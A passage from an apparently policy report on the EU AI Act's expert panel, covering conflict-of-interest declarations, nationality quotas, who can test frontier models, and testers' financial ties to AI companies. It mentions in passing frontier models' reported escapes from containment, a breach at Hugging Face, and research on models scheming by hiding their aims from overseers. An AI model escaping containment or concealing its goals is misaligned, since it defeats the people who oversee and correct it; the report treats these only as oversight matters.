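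The ban does not cover a researcher whose spouse works at an AI company if she has no contract of her own. But her household income may depend on the company, and her spouse may own shares in it. Officials could reasonably restrict a researcher whose spouse leads the company's safety testing but not one whose spouse is an accountant there, because the accountant has less to fear from the panel's questions. The form requires the employer's name, the period and a description of the interest, but does not specify how much detail to give about the spouse's job.

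Experts promise to notify the Commission promptly of any change to their answers, including "upcoming activities", and to complete a new form. A member who has agreed to join a company next year must therefore declare this, even if she has not yet signed a contract and the ban does not apply. It is less clear whether talks about a job count. The implementing regulation sets no regular date for renewing the declaration, whereas the EU's medicines law requires the agency's experts to declare their financial interests every year and any specific interests at each meeting. A yearly form would prompt AI experts to check whether their shares had crossed the threshold or their department had received a new grant.

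### What the published declarations leave out

The European Commission's page on the panel has a single PDF with the members' biographies and declarations. A comparable United Nations panel has disclosed less. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the UN panel for naming its donors in its first report without including individual members' declarations of interests. They also pointed out that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". Likewise, listing members' interests is not the same as managing the influence of those interests.

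The EU panel's declarations can show that a member received a company grant, but not whether officials considered it a conflict, what restrictions they imposed if they did, or why they thought those restrictions were enough. The regulation requires the Secretariat to publish names, CVs, declarations, rules of procedure, opinions and the results of hearings, with some exceptions for confidential material, but does not require it to publish conflict assessments. If a member with a grant from OpenAI works on a task about OpenAI, the public therefore can't tell whether officials judged the grant harmless or failed to enforce a restriction.

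The form does not require experts to state the size of a grant, fee or investment, though they can add it. An expert may therefore describe EUR 12,000 of shares and EUR 1.2 million of shares in the same words, and readers cannot infer from a short entry that a tie is small.

The duty to publish also covers only appointed members. Outsiders cannot see the declarations of people the Commission refused or of those on the reserve list, so they cannot check whether it treated similar ties alike. For example, they could not tell if it had refused one professor with a company grant and appointed another with a similar grant.

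The Commission takes technical measures to keep the forms out of search results, so a journalist who searches for a member's name and a company will not find the declaration. They have to know about the Commission's page and open the file there. There is a reasonable case for this, because the forms may contain information about spouses, parents and children who never applied for a public role. But it makes casual scrutiny less likely, and public scrutiny is one of the reasons given in the call's privacy statement for publishing the forms.

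An expert's declaration is public only while the expert is a member. The AI Office also plans to keep applicants' personal data only for the panel's term, which ends in mid-2028. A legal challenge can continue after that. The Commission refused to authorise D & A Pharma's drug in July 2020, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in March 2024. If the Commission fined an AI company in early 2028 and the case took equally long, the judgment would come in late 2031, more than three years after the term ended. The Commission would presumably keep the files it needed to defend itself, but the company and the press might have to rely on copies they had saved.

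## How members are chosen for expertise, nationality and gender

Experts with no ties to AI companies, or with declared ties that officials accept, must still qualify on expertise. The Commission must then follow rules on nationality and gender when choosing among them. Each step narrows the pool of independent people who understand frontier models.

### The expertise filter

Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise. "Sociotechnical" refers to how a technology and the society around it affect each other. The European Commission set out the details in its call. Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. Finally, they had to substantiate their expertise in at least one of eight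 areas:

1. evaluating general-purpose models, for example with benchmarks, adversarial testing or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to carry out a task;
2. methods for assessing risk, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use);
3. ways to reduce risk, from safety training, filters and watermarks to companies' procedures for responding to incidents;
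4. risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, manipulation of populations, loss of control and discrimination;
5. cyber offence, such as a model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws;
6. providers' own security, including the theft or leakage of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
7. emergent risks, which come from a model's own tendencies or new capabilities, such as deception, self-replication and recursive self-improvement;
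8. measuring the computing power used in training and checking companies' figures for it.

Candidates need expertise in only one area, so someone could qualify with published work on benchmarks without having tested a frontier model. A lawyer could qualify through fundamental rights assessments, which the call lists under evaluation. That breadth suits the panel's remit, but a candidate who meets the requirement may not be able to check OpenAI's account of a containment breach.

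Neither the regulation nor the call reserves a number of seats for each area. The Future of Life Institute had wanted "proportionate representation" across fields and enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models. The final regulation requires neither, although the call's eight areas cover most of the technical subjects the institute listed. ACM, by contrast, had asked for skills in ethics, law and the behavioural sciences, which the final text allows for.

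If each member covered one area and the Commission spread them evenly, each area would have seven or eight experts, and a task normally needs three. A few conflicts of interest in one area could therefore leave the Commission with little choice of experts, even on a panel of 60. Demand for experts will also be uneven, because the panel's first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control, depend far more on the first, fourth, fifth and seventh areas than on the measurement of computing power.

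The requirement of scientific impact favours people who publish. An engineer who has spent ten years inside a company may know more about training frontier models than most professors, but have published little because the employer kept the work secret. Applicants can substitute experience for a PhD, but the call provides no similar alternative to scientific impact. The impact requirement may also count against younger applicants. Zenner wanted members in their twenties and thirties who do hands-on work on frontier AI, and warned against "a panel of retirees".

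Candidates could add an optional statement from a public authority in an EEA country vouching for their scientific expertise. The regulation gives governments no right to nominate members, but Zenner still urged the Commission not to "blindly trust" national recommendations and to look for the best candidates itself.

### The national quotas

Article 3(4) of the regulation requires the panel to have at least one and no more than three nationals of each EEA country (the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). EEA nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

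On a panel of 60, at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48, must go to EEA nationals, and the other 12 are open to people of any nationality. One member from each EEA country fills 30 of the 48, which leaves 18 for additional EEA nationals. With a cap of three members per country, filling all 48 takes at least 16 countries.

A larger panel leaves more seats free of the one-per-country rule, which takes up 30. The regulation lets the Commission choose any number up to 60, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states are represented. The Commission chose 60, which leaves 30 seats free of the rule, compared with ten on a panel of 40.

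Several published accounts get the numbers or the countries slightly wrong, mostly because of Switzerland. Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the EEA, and Article 3(4) covers only EFTA members that are also in the EEA, so a Swiss expert takes one of the 12 seats for outsiders. Zenner counted Swiss nationals towards the 48 seats. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the press release that opened the call, referred loosely to "EU or EFTA Member States". The Future of Life Institute calculated that the national minimum would leave 29 seats, but it leaves 30. Counting Switzerland as a thirty-first country would explain the difference.

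The national minimum has two exceptions. The Commission does not have to appoint anyone from a country with no applicant who meets the call's criteria. It may also depart from the rule if following it would prevent the panel from covering the relevant areas of expertise well enough. Recital 4 of the Commission's regulation mentions only the first exception, which suggests that the drafters may have added the second late.

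The second exception could also apply to the cap. In Article 3(4) both exceptions follow the phrase "at least one and no more than three", so the Commission could argue that a shortage of specialists in biological risk, for example, would justify a fourth German member. Recital 4 weighs against that reading, because it sets the limit of three "in any event". This is the case ACM had warned about. The Commission has not had to decide, because no country has more than three members.

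### The nationality of the 60 members

The European Commission's list of members gives one nationality for each. Counted by country, it produces the following distribution.

| Group | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| EEA, three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EEA, two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
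| EEA, one member each | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
| EEA, no member | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| Outside the EEA, two members each | Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |
| Outside the EEA, one member each | Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 5 |

EEA nationals hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum, and nationals of other countries hold 11. All 27 member states have at least one member, and seven have the maximum allowed. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without a member. The Commission gives no reason on its page, but the country has about 40,000 people and may well have had no qualified applicant.

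According to the same page, the Commission selected at most three nationals "from each country". The regulation caps the number of nationals only for EEA countries, so in principle all 12 seats for non-EEA nationals could have gone to Americans. Americans received two of them.

The regulation has no rule for people with two nationalities. A French-Canadian expert could count as French and take one of France's three places, or count as Canadian and take one of the 12. The Commission's list gives only one nationality per person, so readers cannot tell whether this choice arose.

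### Gender and the reserve list

The Commission must ensure gender balance "to the extent possible". When two candidates are equally qualified, Article 3(5) requires it to prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. The Commission's page confirms that officials applied this preference, but neither the page nor the press release on the appointments gives the number of women and men.

The tie-break applies only when officials judge two candidates equally qualified. The regulation does not explain how to compare, for example, a specialist in nuclear risk with a specialist in watermarking, so the number of ties would depend on how strictly officials compare candidates. Nationality also carries more legal weight than gender. If the Commission had to choose between a woman from a country that already had three members and an equally qualified man from a country that had none, the quotas would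 require it to choose the man.

Candidates who meet the criteria but do not get a seat go onto the reserve list, which lasts for the whole two-year term. The Future of Life Institute opposed taking replacements from this list, because a fresh call would reach people who had been busy the first time or had gained experience since. The objection has some force in AI, since applications closed in September 2025 and in early 2028 the Commission could be choosing from people who applied more than two years earlier. But a new call takes time, and the first led to appointments almost a year after it opened.

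The national rules are looser for replacements. The Commission need only "aim to ensure" continuity of expertise, geographic representation and gender balance, so it could replace the sole Estonian with a better-qualified Dane. The four-fifths rule is not loosened in this way. With 49 EEA nationals on the panel, the Commission can replace one of them with a non-EEA national, but a second such replacement would take the number below the required 48.

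### Who wanted the quotas

Zenner blames the member states for the quotas, saying they used their power over the implementing regulation to press the Commission into accepting them. *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, confirms that the Commission had to adopt the regulation under the EU's examination procedure. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the text, and the Commission cannot simply adopt it over the committee's objection. The final regulation records that it is in line with the committee's opinion.

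The published record doesn't show when or how the states applied pressure. Digital Policy Alert describes geographical representation as part of the October 2024 draft, and ACM was already commenting on the cap of three that November. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes between the draft and the final text on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency, but did not list the quotas among them. If governments insisted on the quotas, they probably did so before the draft became public. The Act also obliges the Commission to ensure fair geographical representation, so some rule on nationality was likely whatever the governments wanted, though the Act does not require one seat per country.

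### The case for them

The Future of Life Institute supported the quotas on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a minimum of one member per country gives balanced representation and a maximum prevents a few countries from dominating. The institute also wanted Europeans to have the decisive say when the panel votes on a qualified alert, recommends a chair or adopts its rules of procedure.

That last argument justifies a European majority but not one of four-fifths. A simple majority of the 60 members is 31, so 31 EEA nationals voting together could carry any of these decisions. The four-fifths share also affects requests for company documents, which need the support of a third of the members, or 20 people. Even if the panel had the maximum of 12 members from outside the EEA, they would need eight EEA nationals to join them. This probably does not matter, since nothing suggests that experts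 would vote by nationality.

The panel's duty to help national authorities is a more practical argument for taking nationality into account. Under Article 14 of the regulation, the AI Office must consider whether all member states have effective access to experts when it decides on an authority's request. A member who knows a country's language, law and officials could be useful, especially in a small state whose authority has few technical staff. However, the authority can't insist on a member from its own country. The Commission chooses the members for each request, mainly for their expertise and availability.

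Panel members legally sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, used labels such as "Representing Italy" when it announced its members' appointments to the panel, although it also noted that they sit in a personal capacity.

### Whether the quotas cost the panel expertise

Zenner's main objection is that the quotas could keep out the specialists the panel needs most. He questioned whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert ready for frontier AI, and wanted the Commission to use its exceptions. He said Europe should pick renowned researchers, including independent evaluators, who follow frontier developments and can challenge companies' claims. He argued that earlier expert groups had consisted of AI generalists and produced mixed results.

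Malta and Cyprus each have a member, which shows that the Commission found applicants who met its criteria. This does not refute Zenner, because those criteria are broad and Zenner was asking for something more demanding.

The nationality quotas restrict expertise less than they appear to, because they are based on citizenship rather than place of work. A Swede who has spent her career testing models in California counts as an EEA national. The Institute for Technology and Humanity at the University of Cambridge lists three current academics from one of its centres on the panel: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. They fill Irish, Italian and Spanish places but work outside the EEA. Alessandro Abate, another Italian member, is at Oxford.

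Conversely, the quota counts foreign nationals who work in Europe as outsiders, although it is meant to secure European expertise. Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko both do research in Tübingen, Germany, but as Egyptian and Ukrainian nationals they take up two of the 12 places for outsiders. Of the ten members affiliated with ELLIS, seven are EEA nationals, two of whom work in Britain, and the other three all have posts at German institutes. Ten people from one network cannot represent the whole panel, but they show how much nationality and workplace can differ.

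The panel's make-up gives a rough upper limit on how many seats the one-per-country rule changed. If the Commission otherwise chose purely on expertise, the rule could have affected only the 16 countries with exactly one member, because countries with two or three received more than it required. So at most 16 seats, or 27% of the panel, went to someone who would not have been chosen without the rule. The real number is almost certainly lower. The panel nominated Ireland's only member as its chair, for example, which suggests he would have been chosen anyway. The limit would be too low, though, if the Commission gave some countries a second member for balance.

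The other two limits are harder to assess. The cap may have kept out a fourth expert from any of the seven countries that have three. These include some of the EU's largest countries, so ACM's concern applies here. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to outsiders, so that limit did not strictly bind. But the unused place does not prove that no good candidate was left, and without the limit the Commission might have appointed more people from the United States or Britain.

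The number of applicants would help settle the matter, but the reports differ. Zenner wrote of "hundreds" a month and a half after the call closed. In June 2026 the Czech newspaper Metro quoted a spokesman for the Technical University of Ostrava, where both Czech members work, as saying there were more than 1,000. Neither man gave a source, and the university, which was celebrating its success, had a reason to prefer the higher number. The Commission gave no figure in its announcements of the appointments.

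With 1,000 applicants, fewer than one in 16 got a seat, compared with one in five if there had been 300. Zenner's question depends on how many strong candidates each small country had, which even the higher total would not show. Malta's digital authority, the MDIA, advertised the call, but if only one Maltese applicant met the criteria, the Commission could not choose between Maltese candidates. The Commission could publish the size of the reserve list by country and area of expertise without naming anyone, which would show where it had real alternatives.

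## Where the skill to test frontier models sits and who pays for it

The Commission needed 60 people who met its criteria and had no disqualifying ties. How hard they were to find depends on where the skill to test frontier models sits. Testing covers four kinds of work, and the companies' lead is much larger in some than in others, although the usual view is that most of the skill is inside the companies.

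### What the work involves

Running a known benchmark is the simplest kind of test. A tester sends the model a published set of questions, scores the answers and compares the result with other models' scores. Once a company sells access through an API, anyone with an account and money for the queries can do this, and free software handles much of the routine work. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, released one such program, Inspect, in 2024. Before a model's release, though, a tester needs the provider's permission.

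Testers need no permission to test a model with published weights, but they have to find machines to run it on. According to the United Nations University, the parameter counts that developers report have stayed near a trillion for three years. Stored at one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need at least 13 chips just to load such a model.

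Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, is harder. A model might score better on a benchmark with more time, clearer instructions, a tool for running code or further training on similar tasks. Safety training can also hide an ability. A model that refuses every question about growing a pathogen scores zero on a test of that knowledge, even if a version without the refusals would answer them all. Outsiders can build tools around a public model, and some do it very well, but only the provider of a closed model can supply a version that does not refuse, allow further training or reveal the full reasoning behind an answer.

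Building a new test takes knowledge of the field it covers. Published benchmarks lose their value as their questions and answers end up in training data, and many dangerous abilities have no good public test. To find out whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen, a team needs microbiologists, a laboratory, volunteers and ethical approval. To test skill in cyber attacks, it needs professional penetration testers. The provider supplies none of this, but the team needs access to the model to try out the test.

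The fourth kind of work is judging a company's own evidence, such as its test results, its risk assessment or its account of an incident. The AI Office has to do this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their models' escapes. Only the company has the raw material. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, describes the most capable systems as the least transparent, because developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The AI Office can demand such information by law, which most outside testers cannot. But whoever reads the documents still has to notice what is missing, and people learn to do that mainly by training and monitoring large models.

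Some of this skill exists in other professions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow accounting's distinction between an audit, which checks a company's records, and assurance, which also examines how the company produced them. Their method uses structured interviews with everyone responsible for a system and a scale for grading each stage of the work. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and asked six experts for their views. Neither tool resembles a frontier model, so the trial shows only that an outsider can examine an AI developer's process in an orderly way.

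### What the figures on industry's lead measure

Industry now builds over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and this is the figure people quote most often. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the share was nearly 90% in 2024 and that Epoch AI, the research organisation that keeps the underlying list, found no notable model from academia that year. Epoch counts a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, has historical importance or came into wide use. The list therefore includes models well below the frontier. Developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

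A count of models is weak evidence of who can test them. A professor who has never trained a large model may still be good at finding faults in one, just as a crash-test engineer does not need to have built a car. The count is better evidence of who can do the fourth kind of work, where experience of training matters most.

The figures on computing power have the same limitation. The computing power used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, or about fivefold each year. Stanford HAI reports slower growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, apparently for the total supply of AI hardware. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four 80-gigabyte processors could not load the trillion-parameter model described above.

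*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on the EU, concludes that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge" claims about frontier systems. This is convincing for reproduction, because checking how a training method affects a model can mean training another one. It is less convincing for scrutiny of a finished model that anyone can buy access to, because the model runs on the developer's machines and the tester pays per query.

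*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research, US$1.5 billion. It also finds that companies' safety research concentrates on work before a model's release, including alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and evaluation, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Industry's lead is therefore probably greatest in the testing the panel needs for loss of control, and smallest in testing for discrimination and other social effects.

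The figures on people are older and less clear. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). There are signs of a change since then. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a second-hand summary, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024 and that they "all entered academia". That is unlikely to be literally true so soon after industry was hiring seven in ten, but it may mean that universities absorbed the whole increase. In that case, for every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there would be 122 in 2024, and industry would still have hired 71 of them, a 58% majority.

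Most papers on foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, come from academia. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 from academic institutions and 1,425 from industry. However, Google and Microsoft published the most papers of any institutions, and the average output per institution was similar in the two groups, at about eight or nine papers. Many people outside the companies therefore study these models, but they are spread over 611 institutions, and their papers do not necessarily involve testing frontier models.

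### Testers outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence on whether a public body can employ people with the skill to test frontier models. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 its recruitment pages listed a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It offered pay of up to £145,000, much of it a special allowance on top of the civil-service salary. Frontier companies pay senior researchers far more, but the institute still hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer.

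In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, covering biology, cyber attacks and software development. By the end of 2025 the institute said it had tested more than 30 models. A government can therefore build a team skilled at eliciting models' capabilities and designing tests within about two years, for a small fraction of what a frontier company spends.

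The British case is less reassuring on independence. Some of the institute's senior staff used to work at the companies they now test, and the institute relies on the companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models because no British law requires them to provide it. The AI Office is in a stronger position on access, since Article 92 lets it demand access to a model on the EU market. But that power is of little use without a team that can use it, and the British experience suggests that building one takes exceptional pay and people with industry backgrounds.

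METR, a non-profit based in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. It has stated that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credit. Most of its funding comes from donations, the largest of which came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors brought together by the conference organiser TED. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. This was work of the fourth kind, judging what happened inside a company's systems, and it shows that outsiders can do such work when the company opens its records.

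Apollo Research started in London as a non-profit funded by philanthropic grants. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo has worked closely with developers, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to test a way of training models not to scheme. Such projects give Apollo knowledge that few outsiders have. But Apollo may later have to judge models trained with a method it helped to develop, which could make it reluctant to find fault even if no money is involved.

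Universities have much of the subject knowledge needed for new tests but seldom have a standing arrangement with a provider. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* argues more generally that independent evaluation requires access to the platforms on which the models run. Governments have started to pay for some of this access. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a national AI research resource. That would help academics work with open models but would not give them access to unreleased closed ones.

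OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for external safety checks in September 2026 while developing private oversight systems of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). A company that picks its own evaluators can leave out any that have embarrassed it, so testers who want to be invited back have a reason to be careful about what they report, even if their contracts guarantee freedom to publish.

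### How testers come to depend on the companies

Payment is the most obvious tie between outside assessors and AI developers. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it offers assessors money or credit for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable findings, but an assessor who relies on such contracts for income still has a reason to please the company in order to be hired again.

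FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how payment can compromise a test without anyone altering a score. Epoch AI built it with dozens of mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The contract barred Epoch from revealing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, but readers who saw o3's score on the day of the announcement could not know that OpenAI had funded the test.

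Free access and credit create a weaker tie that is very hard to avoid. METR accepts them but refuses payment, which is reasonable because a tester who paid full price for millions of queries would be giving money to the company it was examining. A tester who rents machines to run an open model is still likely to pay an AI developer, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control over two-thirds of the global cloud market and all three develop their own models.

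Companies can also limit what testers publish. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the training. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Some review is legitimate, since a report might reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model, but communications staff have no particular expertise in judging either risk. METR's disclosure was the best protection readers had, and the panel would do well to ask for the same disclosure from any outside tester whose work it relies on.

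Research grants reach further into universities than testing contracts do. In 2023 OpenAI launched a US$10 million programme of grants for work on controlling very capable models, open to academics, non-profits and graduate students. Such programmes are not enough to establish ICCL's charge that companies have "captured" academia, because a grant is evidence of an opportunity for influence, not of its effect. But a department with several of these grants has funding it could lose.

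Money can also pass through several organisations before it reaches an expert. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UK institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026 and funded 60 projects. OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million. One grant, of up to £697,756, went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the programme's advisory board and on the EU's scientific panel. The British government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants. The link between OpenAI and LawZero is therefore weak, but it shows why an expert who fills in a declaration honestly may not know whose money pays for her work.

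Shares give a company influence over former employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back shares that former staff had earned, and it released most of them from the agreements. Even without such an agreement, former employees who hold shares gain when the company does well.

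People move in both directions between AI companies and the bodies that test or oversee them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and company staff have also moved to the British institute. In the other direction, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up that institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Former staff are not always lenient towards the companies they left. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His case raises a different question of impartiality, because his former employers could object that he had already made up his mind.

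The last channel is philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Apollo Research received Open Philanthropy funding when it started. A tester with such funding has no contract with Anthropic and may never have spoken to anyone there, but part of the donor's wealth depends on how the company does. The donor may care far more about safety than about the investment, and many of the grants pay for work that creates difficulties for the companies. But outsiders cannot check a donor's motives, and ties of this kind are at the centre of a dispute at the United Nations.

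### The dispute over the UN's panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 for three years. The panel assesses research and has no power to regulate. Capital FM reported that when UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the members, he said they would serve independently of any government, company or institution.

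Two members of the UN panel work for AI companies. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report on the nominations, identifies Joelle Barral as a head of research and engineering at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. The EU's ban would exclude both. The UN accepts members from the private sector on the basis that they serve in a personal capacity. According to the UN's *FAQ*, they must also disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

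The Straits Times reported that when a journalist asked Barral, a DeepMind executive, about Coxon's warning at a panel event in September 2026, she answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The remark is poor evidence that her employer influenced her, because Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with him, also argued at the event for a calmer debate.

In their July critique of the panel's missing declarations, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University also objected that its first report omitted how much its donors gave and on what conditions. The named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The researchers stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They asked for published declarations and a standing committee on conflicts, with rules on recusal. They also disclosed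 that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives EU and foundation grants.

Their most useful point for the EU is that the UN panel's report relied heavily on material from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what models can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, cites a passage on dangerous cyber abilities whose sources were two Anthropic pages and a blog post by a partner in an Anthropic project. Excluding company employees from a panel does not solve this problem if the members have only company data to work with.

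The sharpest accusation came on 25 September 2026 from the British newspaper Byline Times. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Nafeez Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". That could mean the UN admitted that something went wrong, or that it restated its ordinary position that members have interests, declare them and stand aside where necessary. Kahl's description in November fits the second reading. He wrote that the UN had assessed declarations before nominating members and agreed on measures, including recusal, where they were needed, and he held the panel up as an example of good practice.

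Two panel members work for providers. The UN has named its donors but not the amounts they gave, and it had published no individual declarations when Tucker and colleagues wrote in July. The claim that members' ties to investors in OpenAI and Anthropic compromised the panel remains an allegation. A tie to a donor who has also invested in a company is less direct than a tie to the company itself, and neither Ahmed's headline nor the Umeå critique establishes that any such tie changed a finding. The UN could settle much of the argument by publishing the declarations and the measures it agreed on for each member.

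In October, the same critics raised an objection that declarations could not answer. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson complained that the UN panel's first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, treated the breach mainly as a fault in the models and gave too little weight to the company's responsibility. They also objected that the brief and some of the research it cited, including METR's investigation, described the models' written reasoning as if it revealed human motives. The brief did attribute the models' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access, which weakens the first complaint. But the second points to a real risk that experts who learned to study models from the same small group of companies and testers share their assumptions, whoever pays them.

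The EU has done better than the UN on employment and disclosure, since it bans employees of providers from its panel and publishes members' declarations. But it is no better protected against the kind of tie Ahmed described, because an expert who declares a foundation's grant doesn't have to state what the foundation or its donors own.

### How far the premise holds

Thousands of academics can run known benchmarks, so the skill for this work does not sit mostly in industry. The obstacles are the cost of queries and, before a model's release, getting the provider's permission. The panel should have no trouble finding members without company ties to run these tests.

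Skill at elicitation, meaning getting the most out of a model, does mostly sit in industry. Companies do this constantly with their own models, using versions and tools that outsiders rarely see. The UK AI Security Institute and METR show that independent teams can do it too, but such teams are few, recruit some of their best people from the companies, and can keep their skills current only while the companies give them access. An expert who has not had that access for two years may well be out of date.

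New tests in biology, cyber security and similar fields depend mainly on knowledge that universities, hospitals, security firms and governments already have. Companies have more money and know sooner which abilities are about to appear, but they also have to hire the specialists. For these tests, the claim that expertise sits in industry is at most half true, and it is weakest for social harms, which get less attention from companies.

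Industry's advantage is greatest in judging a company's internal evidence, which is also the skill the AI Office needs most in its first case. The law can force a company to hand over its records, but the people who have worked with such records are mostly current or former staff. Auditors and safety engineers from other industries could supply part of this expertise, because they are used to examining how an organisation reached its conclusions. However, the call for panel members requires proven scientific impact on AI, which makes it harder for them to qualify.

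## Who was appointed in June 2026

The selection rules favour people who publish, and the 60 appointments reflect that. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. This list does not include industry, because company employees are banned from the panel. Members can still have industry experience, and at least five have done research or policy work for companies that develop AI. The Commission's press release of 1 June lists industry among members' fields of experience, along with frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and societal impact.

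Members' own declarations are in the PDF on the Commission's page. The counts below come instead from employers' announcements, published papers, companies' acknowledgements and members' public statements, so they are partial and give only a minimum. These sources can show that a tie exists, but not how the member described it in the declaration or whether officials thought it mattered.

### Where the members work

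Employers announced many of the appointments. ELLIS listed the posts held by its ten researchers, and the University of Cambridge, the Technical University of Ostrava and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026), named their own staff. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the posts of Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel. For another 18 members, the table uses the employer named in their earlier published work, and some may have changed employer since.

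| Main employer | Named by an institution | Named in earlier published work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Abate, Bengio, Cygert, Heintz, Hernández-Orallo, Jin, Nowaková, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi, de Rijke, Zelinka | Castets-Renard, Finck, Gómez-Pérez, Growiec, Paleka, Pannu, Quattrociocchi, Radu, Samwald, Simon | 21 |
| Research institute outside a university | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Del Ser, Fritz | | 4 |
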